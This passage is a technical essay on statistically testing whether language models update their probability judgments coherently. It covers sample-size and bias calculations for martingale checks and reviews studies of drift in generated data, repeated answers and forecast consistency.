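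Rewording the prompts separates unstable answers from inconsistent ones. Potash asks some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a model's answers merely vary with the wording, the gaps scatter around zero, whereas a real inconsistency keeps the gap away from zero in every wording. Potash measures gaps in log-odds, but his correction works the same way for probabilities.

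1. Their mean is 0.06, and its square is 0.0036.
2. Their variance is 0.0016, and an average of three wordings still contains a third of that as noise, about 0.0005.
3. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0031, whose square root is about 0.055.

A single claim gives only a rough estimate, so Potash averages the corrected squared gaps over many claims before taking the square root. Squaring also keeps a positive gap on one claim from canceling a negative gap on another.

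Separate calls keep the measurements independent. If the model can see its earlier answer of 0.30, it can repeat that number to stay consistent, and if it can see evidence from earlier samples, it will update on several reports at once. Kim and colleagues do show the model its earlier answers, because in their test those answers are the evidence. When the background contains a list whose order shouldn't matter, the tester can also shuffle the list before each sample, as Falck and colleagues did, so that the result doesn't depend on one arrangement.

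The last control tests the procedure itself. Falck and colleagues ran their sampling and statistics 300 times on an ordinary Bayesian model to find how large a deviation chance alone would produce, then compared the language models with that range. A tester can do the same with a few lines of code that imitate the coherent infection predictor. If the gap for this predictor is larger than chance would produce, the procedure is faulty. For example, leaving top-p at 0.6 by mistake would remove every positive result and produce a gap of −0.20.

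## How many samples are needed, and where does bias come from?

Even for a coherent predictor, an average over a limited number of samples will rarely equal c exactly, so a tester has to know how large a gap chance alone can produce. Some ways of summarizing the gap also add bias, an error that doesn't average out when the tester measures the gap on more claims.

### The variance of the average

Let V be the variance of c(E), meaning the average squared distance of the posterior credences from their mean, s. If the tester draws N independent pieces of evidence, the variance of their average is V/N. Its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of the chance error. For the coherent predictor in the infection example,

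V = 0.38 × (0.632 − 0.30)² + 0.62 × (0.097 − 0.30)² = 0.067.

With 100 samples, the standard error is √(0.067/100), or about 0.026.

The tester can put a limit on V before collecting any data:

1. Every credence lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the credence itself.
2. Hence the average of c(E)² is at most the average of c(E), which is s.
3. V equals the average of c(E)² minus s², so V is at most s − s², or s(1−s).
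4. For a coherent predictor s = c, so V ≤ c(1−c).

At c = 0.30 the limit is 0.21. V reaches it only if the evidence always settles the claim, and the infection test is much less informative. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines the uncertainty of a credence c as c(1−c) and proves that the expected squared change in a Bayesian's credence equals the expected fall in this uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.143, and the difference is V.

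To find the number of samples, the tester first chooses an error rate. At the 5% level, the tester reports a gap if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a false alarm for one coherent predictor in twenty. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d, d has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

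N = 7.85 × V / d².

Detecting a gap of 0.05 with V = 0.067 takes about 210 samples if the tester knows c exactly. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many. A tester who doesn't know V can use its upper limit instead, which gives about 660 samples at c = 0.30 and 785 at c = 0.50, the worst case. An incoherent model can have a different V from a coherent one, so a pilot run gives a better estimate of V if there is time.

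### When each credence comes from yes/no answers

When an interface doesn't show token probabilities, the tester can ask the question K times after each piece of evidence and use the share of "yes" answers as an estimate of c(E). This is nested sampling, because each term in the average is an average of samples.

A single yes/no answer has variance c(E)(1−c(E)). Let W be the average of this quantity over the evidence, which is 0.143 in the example. The variance of the estimated s is then

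(V + W/K) / N.

Increasing K reduces only the second term, because all K answers follow the same piece of evidence. With K = 1, the numerator is V + W = 0.21, and the test needs about 660 samples instead of 210.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) finds the same structure in ordinary benchmarks, with questions in place of evidence. In his example, sampling a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, and sampling more answers can reduce it by at most two thirds in total. The fractions are almost the same in the infection example.

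The best K depends on costs. Let a be the cost of drawing one piece of evidence and b the cost of one answer.

1. One piece of evidence with K answers costs a + Kb, so a budget C pays for N = C/(a + Kb) pieces.
2. The variance is then (V + W/K)(a + Kb)/C, which expands to (Va + Wb + VbK + Wa/K)/C.
3. Only the last two terms depend on K. Their sum is smallest when Vb = Wa/K².
4. Hence K = √(W·a / (V·b)).

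The table shows this for the infection example, again with a target of 80% power to detect a gap of 0.05. Effort is measured in answers.

| Answers per piece of evidence, K | Pieces of evidence needed | Total cost if a = b | Total cost if a = 10b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 1,320 | 7,260 |
| 2 | 436 | 1,308 | 5,232 |
| 5 | 302 | 1,812 | 4,530 |
| 10 | 257 | 2,827 | 5,140 |

The formula gives K = 1.5 when generating a piece of evidence takes as much compute as generating an answer, and K = 4.6 when it takes ten times as much, as it might for a long report followed by a one-word reply. If the model instead writes pages of reasoning before each answer to a one-line test result, the tester should ask only once before drawing new evidence.

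Reading token probabilities removes W, and Miller recommends it wherever the model can answer without reasoning first. He advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers less noisy. At temperature zero, the coherent infection predictor would always answer "no" before the test, "yes" after a positive result and "no" after a negative one. Its average answer would rise from 0 before the test to 0.38 after it, so the tester would record a gap of 0.38 when the true gap is zero.

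### Which measures of the gap are biased

The plain average of yes/no answers is unbiased for any K, even K = 1. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues explain when this holds in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017). If the final quantity depends linearly on the inner averages, a fixed number of inner samples is enough, and the error shrinks at the usual rate as the number of outer samples grows. If the dependence is nonlinear, the estimate generally converges to the wrong value unless the number of inner samples grows too. For a curve that bends upward, such as a square, the bias is always upward.

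Measuring the gap on many claims and averaging the squared gaps is an example of the nonlinear case. The claims are the outer samples, and the pieces of evidence sampled for each claim are the inner ones. With 100 samples per claim, a perfectly coherent predictor shows a root-mean-square gap of about 0.026, which is the standard error. Testing a thousand more claims would measure this 0.026 more precisely but would not reduce it.

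Two repairs make the squared gap unbiased.

- The tester can subtract the estimated noise, V/N, from each squared gap, as Potash does for rewording noise.
- The tester can split the samples into two independent halves, compute a gap from each and multiply the two. Chance errors in the halves are unrelated, so on average the product equals the square of the true gap. Rainforth and colleagues use this device for squares and other whole-number powers.

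The product of halves doesn't require an estimate of the noise, but for a coherent predictor its variance is about twice that of the subtraction method, so it needs about twice as many claims for the same precision. Both methods give negative values for some claims. Replacing these with zero would bring back the upward bias, so the tester should keep them when averaging across claims.

No similar correction exists for absolute gaps. With 100 samples, a coherent predictor in the infection example has a mean absolute gap of about 0.021, and quadrupling the samples only halves it. Counting the claims whose gap exceeds a threshold has a similar problem. Rainforth and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer center that wants to know how many patients have a simulated chance of successful treatment above a cutoff. Noise in the simulations moves some patients' estimates across the cutoff in each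 direction, and the errors need not cancel. If a coherent predictor has V = 0.067 on every claim, 25 samples per claim would put about a third of the measured gaps above a threshold of 0.05, although the true gaps are all zero.

Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), have a more basic problem, because the martingale property applies to credences but not to their log-odds. The coherent infection predictor starts at log-odds of −0.85. After the test, its log-odds are 0.54 or −2.23, with a weighted average of −1.18, which corresponds to a credence of 0.235. The tester should therefore average the credences first and then convert the result to log-odds, as Potash does. Some bias remains because the conversion is nonlinear, but here it is only about −0.03 log-odds with ten samples and −0.003 with a hundred.

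### Rare evidence that changes a lot

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.05 that a regulator will fine a company this year, and a newspaper is investigating the company. The model gives a 1 percent probability to a story that uncovers fraud, which would raise its credence to 0.95. Any other story would lower it to 0.041. The probability-weighted average of these two credences is 0.05, the same as the model's current credence, so the model is coherent.

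A run of 100 samples has a 37 percent chance of containing no fraud story. In such a run, every posterior is 0.041, the gap is −0.009 and the estimated variance is zero, so a standard significance test would indicate a violation with certainty. The true standard error is 0.009, so the gap is only one standard error from zero.

Augenblick and Rabin find the same failure in data sets with many tiny changes in belief, where the usual normal approximation often wrongly rejects Bayesian behavior. Based on simulations, they suggest using their test only when the squared changes in the data add up to at least 3. The run without a fraud story has a total of 0.008, and reaching 3 would take about 370 samples on average. A tester who can't draw that many can replace the estimated variance with its upper limit, c(1−c). The standard error for 100 samples is then 0.022, which is too large to detect small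 gaps but large enough to avoid this false alarm.

Stratified sampling reduces the problem. The tester sorts the possible evidence into categories, samples each one separately, and weights each category's average by the model's probability for that category. In the example, a few fraud stories and a few ordinary ones would be enough. But the tester has to read the 1 percent directly from the model's token probabilities, because estimating it by counting fraud stories in ordinary samples would bring back most of the noise.

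The variance for a given number of samples is smallest when each category's share of the samples is proportional to its probability times the standard deviation within it, a rule called Neyman allocation. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) applies this rule to benchmark questions of equal weight, using a small first round to estimate the standard deviations and a second round to use the remaining samples. For the infection test with one yes/no answer per result, the rule assigns half of the answers to each result. Detecting a gap of 0.05 then takes about 420 answers instead of 660.

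Importance sampling draws evidence from a different distribution, then weights each sample in the same way as when correcting for an altered temperature. If the tester makes half of the newspaper stories uncover fraud, those stories each get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the others each get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Averaging the weighted credences gives a variance about 8 times lower than ordinary sampling. Averaging the weighted changes, c(E) − c, estimates the gap directly and gives a variance about 25 times lower than ordinary sampling.

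Importance sampling is harder to use with long texts. A tester could write a second prompt that makes fraud stories more common, compute each story's probability under both prompts, and weight the story by the ratio. But each probability is a product over hundreds of tokens, so a few stories may get nearly all of the weight. A weighted average of 1,000 stories could then be about as noisy as an unweighted average of five.

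### Noise in the direct credence

So far we have assumed that c is known exactly. If the tester instead estimates c from M readings, each with variance U, and takes them independently of the samples for s, the variance of the estimated gap is the variance of the estimated s plus U/M. In the infection example, if both c and s are estimated from single yes/no answers, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 1,320 answers for c and another 1,320 for s, with a new piece of evidence for each answer used for s.

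An equal split isn't always the most efficient. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proves a square-root rule for dividing a budget between automatic scores and more expensive reference labels, and the same reasoning applies here. If one sample for s has variance A and uses g units of the budget, and one reading of c has variance U and uses b units, then the best ratio of readings to samples is √(U·g / (A·b)). With yes/no answers and evidence that uses ten times as much of the budget as an answer, this gives about 3.3 readings of c for every sample of s. The rule can change a plan considerably. In that paper's own experiment, labels covered 5 percent of the cases, while the best share under the rule was about 17 percent.

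A tester who checks several evidence channels for one claim can use the same estimate of c for all of them, so c is worth measuring more carefully. The gaps are then not independent, because an estimate of c that is 0.03 too low makes every channel's gap 0.03 too high.

Rewording adds noise that these formulas leave out. Repeated readings with a single wording all share whatever error that wording causes, so drawing more samples doesn't remove it. In Potash's tests, the standard deviation of the gap across rewordings ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 log-odds, depending on the model. Near a credence of 0.30, this is roughly 0.03 to 0.13 in probability, which could hide or imitate a gap of 0.05.

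### Testing many claims

A tester with a fixed number of samples can test a few claims thoroughly or many claims roughly. The best choice depends on the summary.

With N samples per claim, the variance of the average signed gap over n claims is (G + V/N)/n, where G is the variance of the true gaps between claims. If adding a claim takes no extra resources, one sample per claim is best, because each additional claim reduces both terms. If adding a claim takes the same resources as drawing one sample, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.05, about five samples per claim is best.

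For the corrected squared gap, one sample per claim would be far too few. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) works out a similar split of a fixed budget between items and repeats, for language models that grade other models' answers. More items reduce the variance from differences between items, and more repeats reduce a noise term that comes from squaring. If the true gaps are normally distributed around zero, the same approach gives a best N of V/G. With V = 0.067 and G = 0.0025, that is 27 samples per claim, which reduces the noise to the size of a typical true gap.

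The tester may also run out of claims. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* found that differences between items accounted for 80 percent of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its plan therefore used the budget on items first, then added new prompt wordings once no items were left. A plan that only added items couldn't improve any further at that point.

An average signed gap can also be zero because positive and negative gaps cancel. Augenblick and Rabin's test avoids this for one common pattern, where a model drifts toward 0.5 from both sides. For a single claim, the expected squared change minus the expected fall in uncertainty equals (1 − 2c)(s − c). This is the martingale gap multiplied by a weight that is positive when c is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, so drift toward 0.5 gives a positive score from either side. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test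 to more than three thousand human forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved on average 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The test can't detect anything at c = 0.5, where the weight is zero. Noise in c also biases the score upward, because the same error enters both the weight and the gap. Using a second, independent reading of c for the weight removes that bias.

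Ten related claims provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Claims about the same bridge share a background, and a model that misreads that background may have similar gaps on all of them. The tester should then treat each bridge, rather than each claim, as the independent unit. Miller calculated the standard error both ways on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage. The correct calculation, which treats passages as the independent units, gave a standard error three times as large as the one that treats questions as independent.

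Finding which individual claims have gaps requires a stricter threshold, because 100 independent tests of a coherent predictor at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, as Potash does for 21 comparisons between models. For 100 claims, the correction raises the samples needed per claim in the infection example from about 210 to about 500.

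### Showing that a gap is small

A test may find no significant gap because it used too few samples. With 25 samples in the infection example, an estimated gap of 0.01 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.09 to +0.11, so the result isn't significant but is still compatible with a gap of 0.10. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

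To show that a gap is small, the tester needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The tester states a tolerance in advance, for example 0.05, and the data must then rule out both a gap of +0.05 or more and a gap of −0.05 or less. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05.

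The infection predictor has no gap, but it still needs enough samples to pass:

| Samples | Chance that the coherent predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0, because the interval is wider than the tolerance allows |
| 100 | 22 percent |
| 230 | 80 percent |

A tolerance of 0.01 would require 25 times as many samples as a tolerance of 0.05, or nearly 5,800. Testing a model with a real but acceptable gap also requires more samples. If the true gap is 0.02, an 80 percent chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.05 requires about 460 samples, because the gap is only 0.03 below the tolerance.

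Lakens recommends basing the tolerance on the smallest effect that would matter. If a hospital treats patients whose probability of infection is above 0.40, a gap of 0.01 will rarely change a decision, while a gap of 0.10 often will. Falck and colleagues similarly consider how a model's predictions will be used. Some of their checks concern a model's remaining uncertainty about an unknown rate after n observations. The variance of that rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so an acceptable error has to be much smaller than 1/n. After 50 coin tosses the variance is only about 0.005, and an error of that size would make the model's uncertainty meaningless.

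### Errors that build up along a path

When a tester looks many observations ahead, the model conditions on a growing amount of its own text. For a coherent predictor, the sampling noise stays manageable because V can't exceed c(1−c) at any path length. At c = 0.30, 660 paths are enough to detect a gap of 0.05 whether each path has one step or a hundred, although longer paths take more compute to generate.

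Small errors add up, because the gap at the end of a path equals the sum of the average changes at each step. If a model's credence rises by an average of 0.002 per step, the gap is 0.20 after 100 steps. Detecting that 0.002 rise by testing a single step would take more than 100,000 samples if V were 0.067.

A model can also derail, for example by repeating itself or switching to another kind of text. If this happens with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one derailment in m steps is 1 − (1−p)^m. A 1 percent chance per step gives a 22 percent chance over 25 steps and a 63 percent chance over 100. Suppose that, in the infection example, derailed paths end at a credence of 0.50 and the other paths still average 0.30. The sampled expectation after 100 steps is then 0.63 × 0.50 + 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.43, a gap of +0.13 that more samples won't reduce.

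Falck and colleagues often saw such failures on long paths in early experiments. They drew their main conclusions from shorter paths, arguing that counting the failures would make the hypothesis of Bayesian learning trivially false. But the gap caused by derailment is a real property of the model's predictive distribution, and it matters to anyone who plans to use long generated paths. A tester can distinguish it from a gap caused by faulty updating by reporting results at several path lengths, with and without the derailed texts.

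## What happens when language models generate further data and condition on it?

The simplest evidence channel is further data of the same kind. In 2024, Falck and colleagues ran the first systematic test that used it. They wanted to check whether language models use approximate Bayesian inference for in-context learning, as several research groups had argued. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If it works by approximate Bayesian inference, the model's predictions should pass the martingale check.

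### Coins, numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues used three artificial tasks in which they knew the true distribution:

- tosses of a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- records of imaginary patients, half of whom have a fever, with a 0.7 chance of a disease if they have the fever and 0.3 if they don't

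According to the prompts, the observations were independent and came from the same distribution, so there was no reason to expect a trend. Replacing the coin's digits with words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released by 2023.

Two statistics summarize the generated data. The first is the average of the first half of each path minus the average of the second half, which should be close to zero. The second, used for the normal distribution, compares the averages of the squared numbers in the two halves, because the spread of the numbers can change while their mean stays the same.

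The second statistic tests whether neighboring tosses are more closely related than distant ones. In exchangeable data, a toss is as informative about the next toss as about one ten places later. Suppose a model imitates a fair coin but copies its previous toss one time in five. Its average is 0.5 at every position, so the first statistic does not detect the fault. But after a 1, the next toss has a 0.60 chance of being 1, and the toss after that has a 0.52 chance. The second statistic multiplies each toss by the difference between the next toss and a later one, then averages the results. For this model the average is about 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.04, but it should be zero for exchangeable data.

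They judged both statistics against the range that contained 95 percent of the results from their reference Bayesian model. For the coin, this model began with a uniform prior over the probability of a 1. In the setting they checked, using a strongly lopsided prior instead moved the limits of the range by only about 0.0001.

| Task | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50 | 25 | Most models stayed within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
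| Coin | 50 | 100 | Models left the range more often |
| Coin | 100 | 1,000 | Llama 2 and Mistral, the only models tested, drifted steadily toward 1 |
| Normal, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 was clearly outside the range |
| Patients | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were outside the range |

(For the patients, the paper's appendix gives 100 and 50 instead of 80 and 40.)

GPT-3.5's pass on the normal distribution is less impressive because its predictions, though steady, were too narrow. The prompt gave the variance as 1, so a Bayesian who is unsure of the mean should generate numbers with a variance slightly above 1. The numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of 0.71.

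A third statistic measured how a model's uncertainty about a fair coin's rate of heads shrinks as it sees more tosses. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 were closer to Bayesian. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst across the tests, and they were the only models with instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. Falck and colleagues suspect that this training made the problem worse, though they had no two models that differed only in instruction tuning.

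### Why short paths pass more easily

The test is much less sensitive on short paths, so the coin results don't show that models are coherent for 25 tosses and only then become incoherent. With 200 paths and a fair coin, chance alone gives the first statistic a 95 percent range of about ±0.028 for paths of 25 tosses and ±0.014 for paths of 100. A steady drift also produces a larger difference between the two halves of a long path.

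Suppose a model always sets the chance of a 1 at 0.05 above the share of ones so far. After 50 tosses, half of them ones, it predicts 0.55. If it then generates more tosses and conditions on them, each one raises the share slightly on average, which raises the next prediction. After 100 generated tosses, the average prediction across runs is about 0.605.

- Over 25 generated tosses, the two halves differ by about 0.010, well inside the range of ±0.028.
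- Over 100 generated tosses, they differ by about 0.026, outside the range of ±0.014.

This model has the same fault from its first prediction, but it would usually pass the short test and fail the long one. The short-path results therefore rule out only fairly large drifts.

Falck and colleagues call this drift an introspective hallucination. Unlike an ordinary hallucination, it need not involve a false statement about the world.

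They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. It would be more accurate to say that these models did not behave like a Bayesian who believes the prompt's statement that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. A Bayesian who suspected a trend could make predictions that drift and still be coherent. The paper also acknowledges that some earlier theories of Bayesian in-context learning don't assume exchangeable data. But for someone who wants to fill in missing patients in a drug trial, a model that ignores the trial's design is as unhelpful as one that isn't Bayesian.

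The paper's main limitation, a deliberate choice, is that it uses only simple, synthetic data. After fine-tuning on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses, the smaller GPT-3 came closer to the martingale property but still failed some of the checks.

### Do positional encodings explain the drift?

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* tries to reconcile these failures with the Bayesian hypothesis. It attributes the failures to positional encodings, which give a transformer each token's position in the text and so let the order of the tosses affect its predictions. The paper claims that the resulting violations shrink in proportion to log n / n as the number of observations n grows, and that predictions averaged over many orderings are close to optimal.

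This plausibly explains why order matters, but it doesn't account well for the drift. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed tosses before generating each path, which should average out most of the effect of their order, and the drift remained. The paper also treats insensitivity to order as equivalent to the martingale property, but neither implies the other. The modified urn described earlier has the martingale property even though order matters in it. Conversely, suppose a model gives the first toss a 0.5 chance of being 1 and every later toss a 0.7 chance, whatever came before. Its predictions don't depend on the order of earlier tosses, but they still drift.

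The paper's experiment also can't distinguish a violation from ordinary learning. It gave GPT-3 sequences with equal numbers of ones and zeros, and measured how much the log-probability of a toss changed when the model saw one more of the preceding tosses. Any predictor that learns will show such a change. On these sequences, an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior would show a change of about 1/n after n tosses, or 0.01 at 100 tosses, while the paper's fitted curve gives about 0.004 there. And the experiment used no data generated by the model, which is where the drift occurred.

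The paper's evidence of near-optimal prediction is that GPT-3 reached 99 percent of the theoretical limit on compression within 20 examples. But the model that always predicts 0.05 too high would also reach 99 percent, since its average loss on a fair coin is 0.698 (in natural-log units), against a minimum of 0.693. Real tosses keep this error from growing, because the share of ones stays near one half whatever the model predicts. If the model instead conditions on tosses it generated itself, the error compounds, because the extra ones raise its later predictions.

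Averaging over orderings still reduces noise. In the GPT-3 experiment, 20 shuffles cut the standard deviation of the predictions to about a quarter. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the orderings share. An appendix makes a weaker claim than the main argument. It describes positional encodings as one sufficient source of order effects and doesn't present this as a theorem about transformers.

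### Answering one question a hundred times

Kim and colleagues ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. In their main prompt, they tell the model to assign a probability to each option and then write 100 answers, one letter per line, each drawn independently from those probabilities. They also tell it not to take its earlier lines into account, so the last line should have the same distribution as the first. Because each answer is a single letter, they can read the model's exact probabilities at every line and need to sample only the lines before it.

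On a question from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning with five options per question, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then leveled off. Across 50 questions from three benchmarks, Llama and OLMo-3-7B showed the same early drift. The paper measures this drift as the distance between a model's prediction for its next answer and its prediction for a later one. It plots these distances without giving their values, so we can compare methods but can't say exactly how large the drift is.

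One remedy that needs no training is to first ask the question in the normal way, in separate calls, and paste one or five of the resulting answers at the top of the list. These seed answers reduced the early drift in both models.

The other remedy is to fine-tune the model with a self-consistency loss:

1. Have the model generate many continuations of the same list.
2. Average its probabilities at an early position over those continuations, and do the same at a later position, up to the sixth.
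3. Treat the later average as a fixed target, and penalize the early average for differing from it.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the penalty, and repeat with other positions and questions.

They trained only on CommonsenseQA questions, using 20 groups of answer paths for Llama and 12 for OLMo. The drift fell sharply on all three benchmarks, and combining the training with seed answers reduced it most.

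The next table gives Llama's accuracy, followed by its calibration error. Calibration error is the difference between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. For example, a model that is always 80 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time has an error of 0.10.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC (science) | TinyMMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
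| Ordinary question | 78.0%, 0.107 | 80.5%, 0.125 | 61.2%, 0.246 |
| List, no seeds | 50.0%, 0.127 | 62.6%, 0.162 | 46.0%, 0.176 |
| List, one seed | 74.0%, 0.152 | 77.8%, 0.170 | 59.2%, 0.154 |
| List, five seeds | 78.0%, 0.197 | 80.7%, 0.126 | 61.2%, 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0%, 0.114 | 81.5%, 0.194 | 62.3%, 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0%, 0.067 | 80.5%, 0.085 | 62.2%, 0.157 |

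Each benchmark has at most 200 questions, so accuracy differences of a point or two could easily be noise, but the 28-point loss on CommonsenseQA is far too large for that. Seeds recover the loss, but they show the model its own ordinary answers, so it is expected for the list to match them.

Less drift did not reliably mean better calibration. Fine-tuning with five seeds gave Llama its lowest error on two of the benchmarks. On TinyMMLU, though, OLMo-3-7B had an error of 0.094 with the plain, drifting list and 0.299 after fine-tuning with five seeds. Kim and colleagues also note that internal consistency doesn't guarantee calibration. The loss doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a model that always answered "A" would minimize it.

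The tables also give no accuracy or calibration results for a fine-tuned model without seeds, which is the most interesting case because the stated aim of the fine-tuning was to make seeds unnecessary.

### Is the violation only temporary?

Kim and colleagues conclude that in question answering the violation is largely transient, while Falck and colleagues found that it grew with the length of the path. These findings are compatible. The coin prompts already contained 20 to 100 observations, which may have steadied the models' first predictions as seed answers do. The remaining drift was slow and could be seen only on long paths. The question-answering prompt starts with no answers, and the violation appears at the beginning. The studies also used different models, so some of the disagreement may come from several years of progress. The newest models in any of these papers are OLMo 3 and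 OLMo 3.1, with at most 32 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these results how much today's largest models drift.

A model can stabilize without becoming coherent because a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, as Kim and colleagues point out. The model that copies one toss in five has a constant average. Yet after it produces a 1, its expected next prediction is 0.52, lower than its present 0.60, and after a 0, the expected next prediction is higher than the present one. These errors cancel in the average over all paths. The paper's distance measure is better than the average curve at detecting them because it starts from particular lists of earlier answers. In practice, though, it samples those lists from the five most likely ones at each length, so it could miss incoherence after an unusual start.

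The gap would remain even if the model were fully coherent after the fifth answer. If its credence starts at 0.80 and settles at 0.50, the martingale gap is −0.30, however steady the credence is from then on. Kim and colleagues compare the early drift to burn-in, the first stretch of a simulation, which statisticians discard when they sample from a complicated distribution. They suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't reach immediately. But statisticians can discard burn-in because the starting point is arbitrary and they designed the simulation to converge to a known target. A martingale check tests the starting point itself, the model's present credence, and nobody has shown that the credence where the model settles is more truly its belief.

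The accuracy results suggest that something like this may happen. Llama answered 78 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly when prompted normally and 50 percent with the unseeded list. If the stabilized list revealed the model's true belief, that belief would be much less accurate than the model's normal answers. However, drift may not explain the whole gap, because the list prompt is long and unusual and might lower accuracy from the first line.

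In the same results, a single seed raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 50 to 74 percent, which contradicts the paper's theoretical claim that seeding leaves the model's average stabilized belief unchanged. If the average belief on every question stayed the same, so would the most probable answer and hence the accuracy. The claim is based on the law of total expectation, which would apply if the seeds came from the list prompt's own distribution, but they come from the ordinary question. Seeding seems to change which belief the model settles on as well as how fast it settles.

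A tester could separate the effect of the changed prompt from the drift by recording three probabilities for each question: the ordinary answer, the first line of the list, and a line after the list has stabilized. If a model gives the correct option 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, the change of prompt accounts for −0.10 and the drift for −0.20. Only the drift is a martingale gap for the repeated answers, and the tester would use it to see directly whether the model returns to the belief it began with or moves to a different one.

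## Do models' direct answers match the averages of their conditional answers?

Kim and colleagues repeated one question, which shows whether a model's answers drift. Testing whether the model weighs outside evidence consistently requires asking about a claim and also about another event or hidden fact that bears on it. The main studies of this kind compare the model's direct credence in the claim with the average of its conditional credences over a few listed outcomes, rather than sampled ones.

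### Simpler rules of probability

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then checked identities such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models' answers broke these rules in the same pattern as people's answers do. Identities with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out near zero, while identities with extra plus terms, like this one, came out too high. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

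Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. In this theory, a person imagines some cases, counts how often the event occurs, and combines the count with a prior centered on 0.5, which pulls every answer toward 0.5. The person then reports a credence p as (1 − 2k)p + k, where k shrinks as they imagine more cases. In the identity above, the true probabilities cancel, leaving k.

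The averaging check barely detects this bias because its weights sum to one, so a model can pass it and still break simpler rules. Suppose the coherent infection predictor from earlier has k = 0.1. Its direct answer rises from 0.30 to 0.34. Its probability of a positive test becomes 0.404, and its two posteriors become 0.605 and 0.177, which have a weighted average of 0.350. That average differs from the direct answer by only 0.01, while the identity above would be off by 0.10.

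Newer models mostly follow the simpler rules of probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on mutually exclusive outcomes and on chains in which one outcome implies another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models including Claude Opus 4.6 rated "A and B" as more probable than A on at most 10 percent of English items. But the same models' estimates moved in the wrong direction on 28 to 33 percent of items testing whether a probability keeps rising or falling as the amount of some factor increases.

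### Forecasts about real events

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, were early to run the averaging check on forecasts. They call it ExpEvidence, and it requires

F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)),

where F is the forecaster's probability, P is the claim and Q is another event. The left side is the direct credence and the right side is the average of the two conditional answers.

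They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write more from news articles. They used another prompt to score 2,000 candidate pairs by how relevant the two questions were to each other, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. GPT-4o then wrote the conditional questions, and they used a further model call to reject sets that didn't have the intended logical structure.

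Some pairs are still only loosely related. In one example, P is that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Q is that the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026. A sensible forecaster would give P nearly the same probability whether or not Q happens, so the average hardly depends on F(Q). For pairs like this, the check mostly tests whether mentioning Q changes the model's answer about P.

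The arbitrage measure is the largest profit a trader could guarantee if the answers were prices in a betting market where trading moves the prices. A set of answers fails if it scores 0.01 or more. For example, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for two rival candidates, one of whom must win, score about 0.01.

The frequentist measure asks whether chance could explain the gap. It imagines a coherent forecaster who estimates each probability from 400 simulated worlds. With c for the direct answer, q for F(Q), and a and b for the answers given Q and given not Q, the measure is

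|qa + (1−q)b − c| / √[c(1−c) + q²a(1−a) + (1−q)²b(1−b) + (a−b)²q(1−q) + 0.001].

The answers fail above 0.129, a threshold that the imagined forecaster would exceed about 1 percent of the time.

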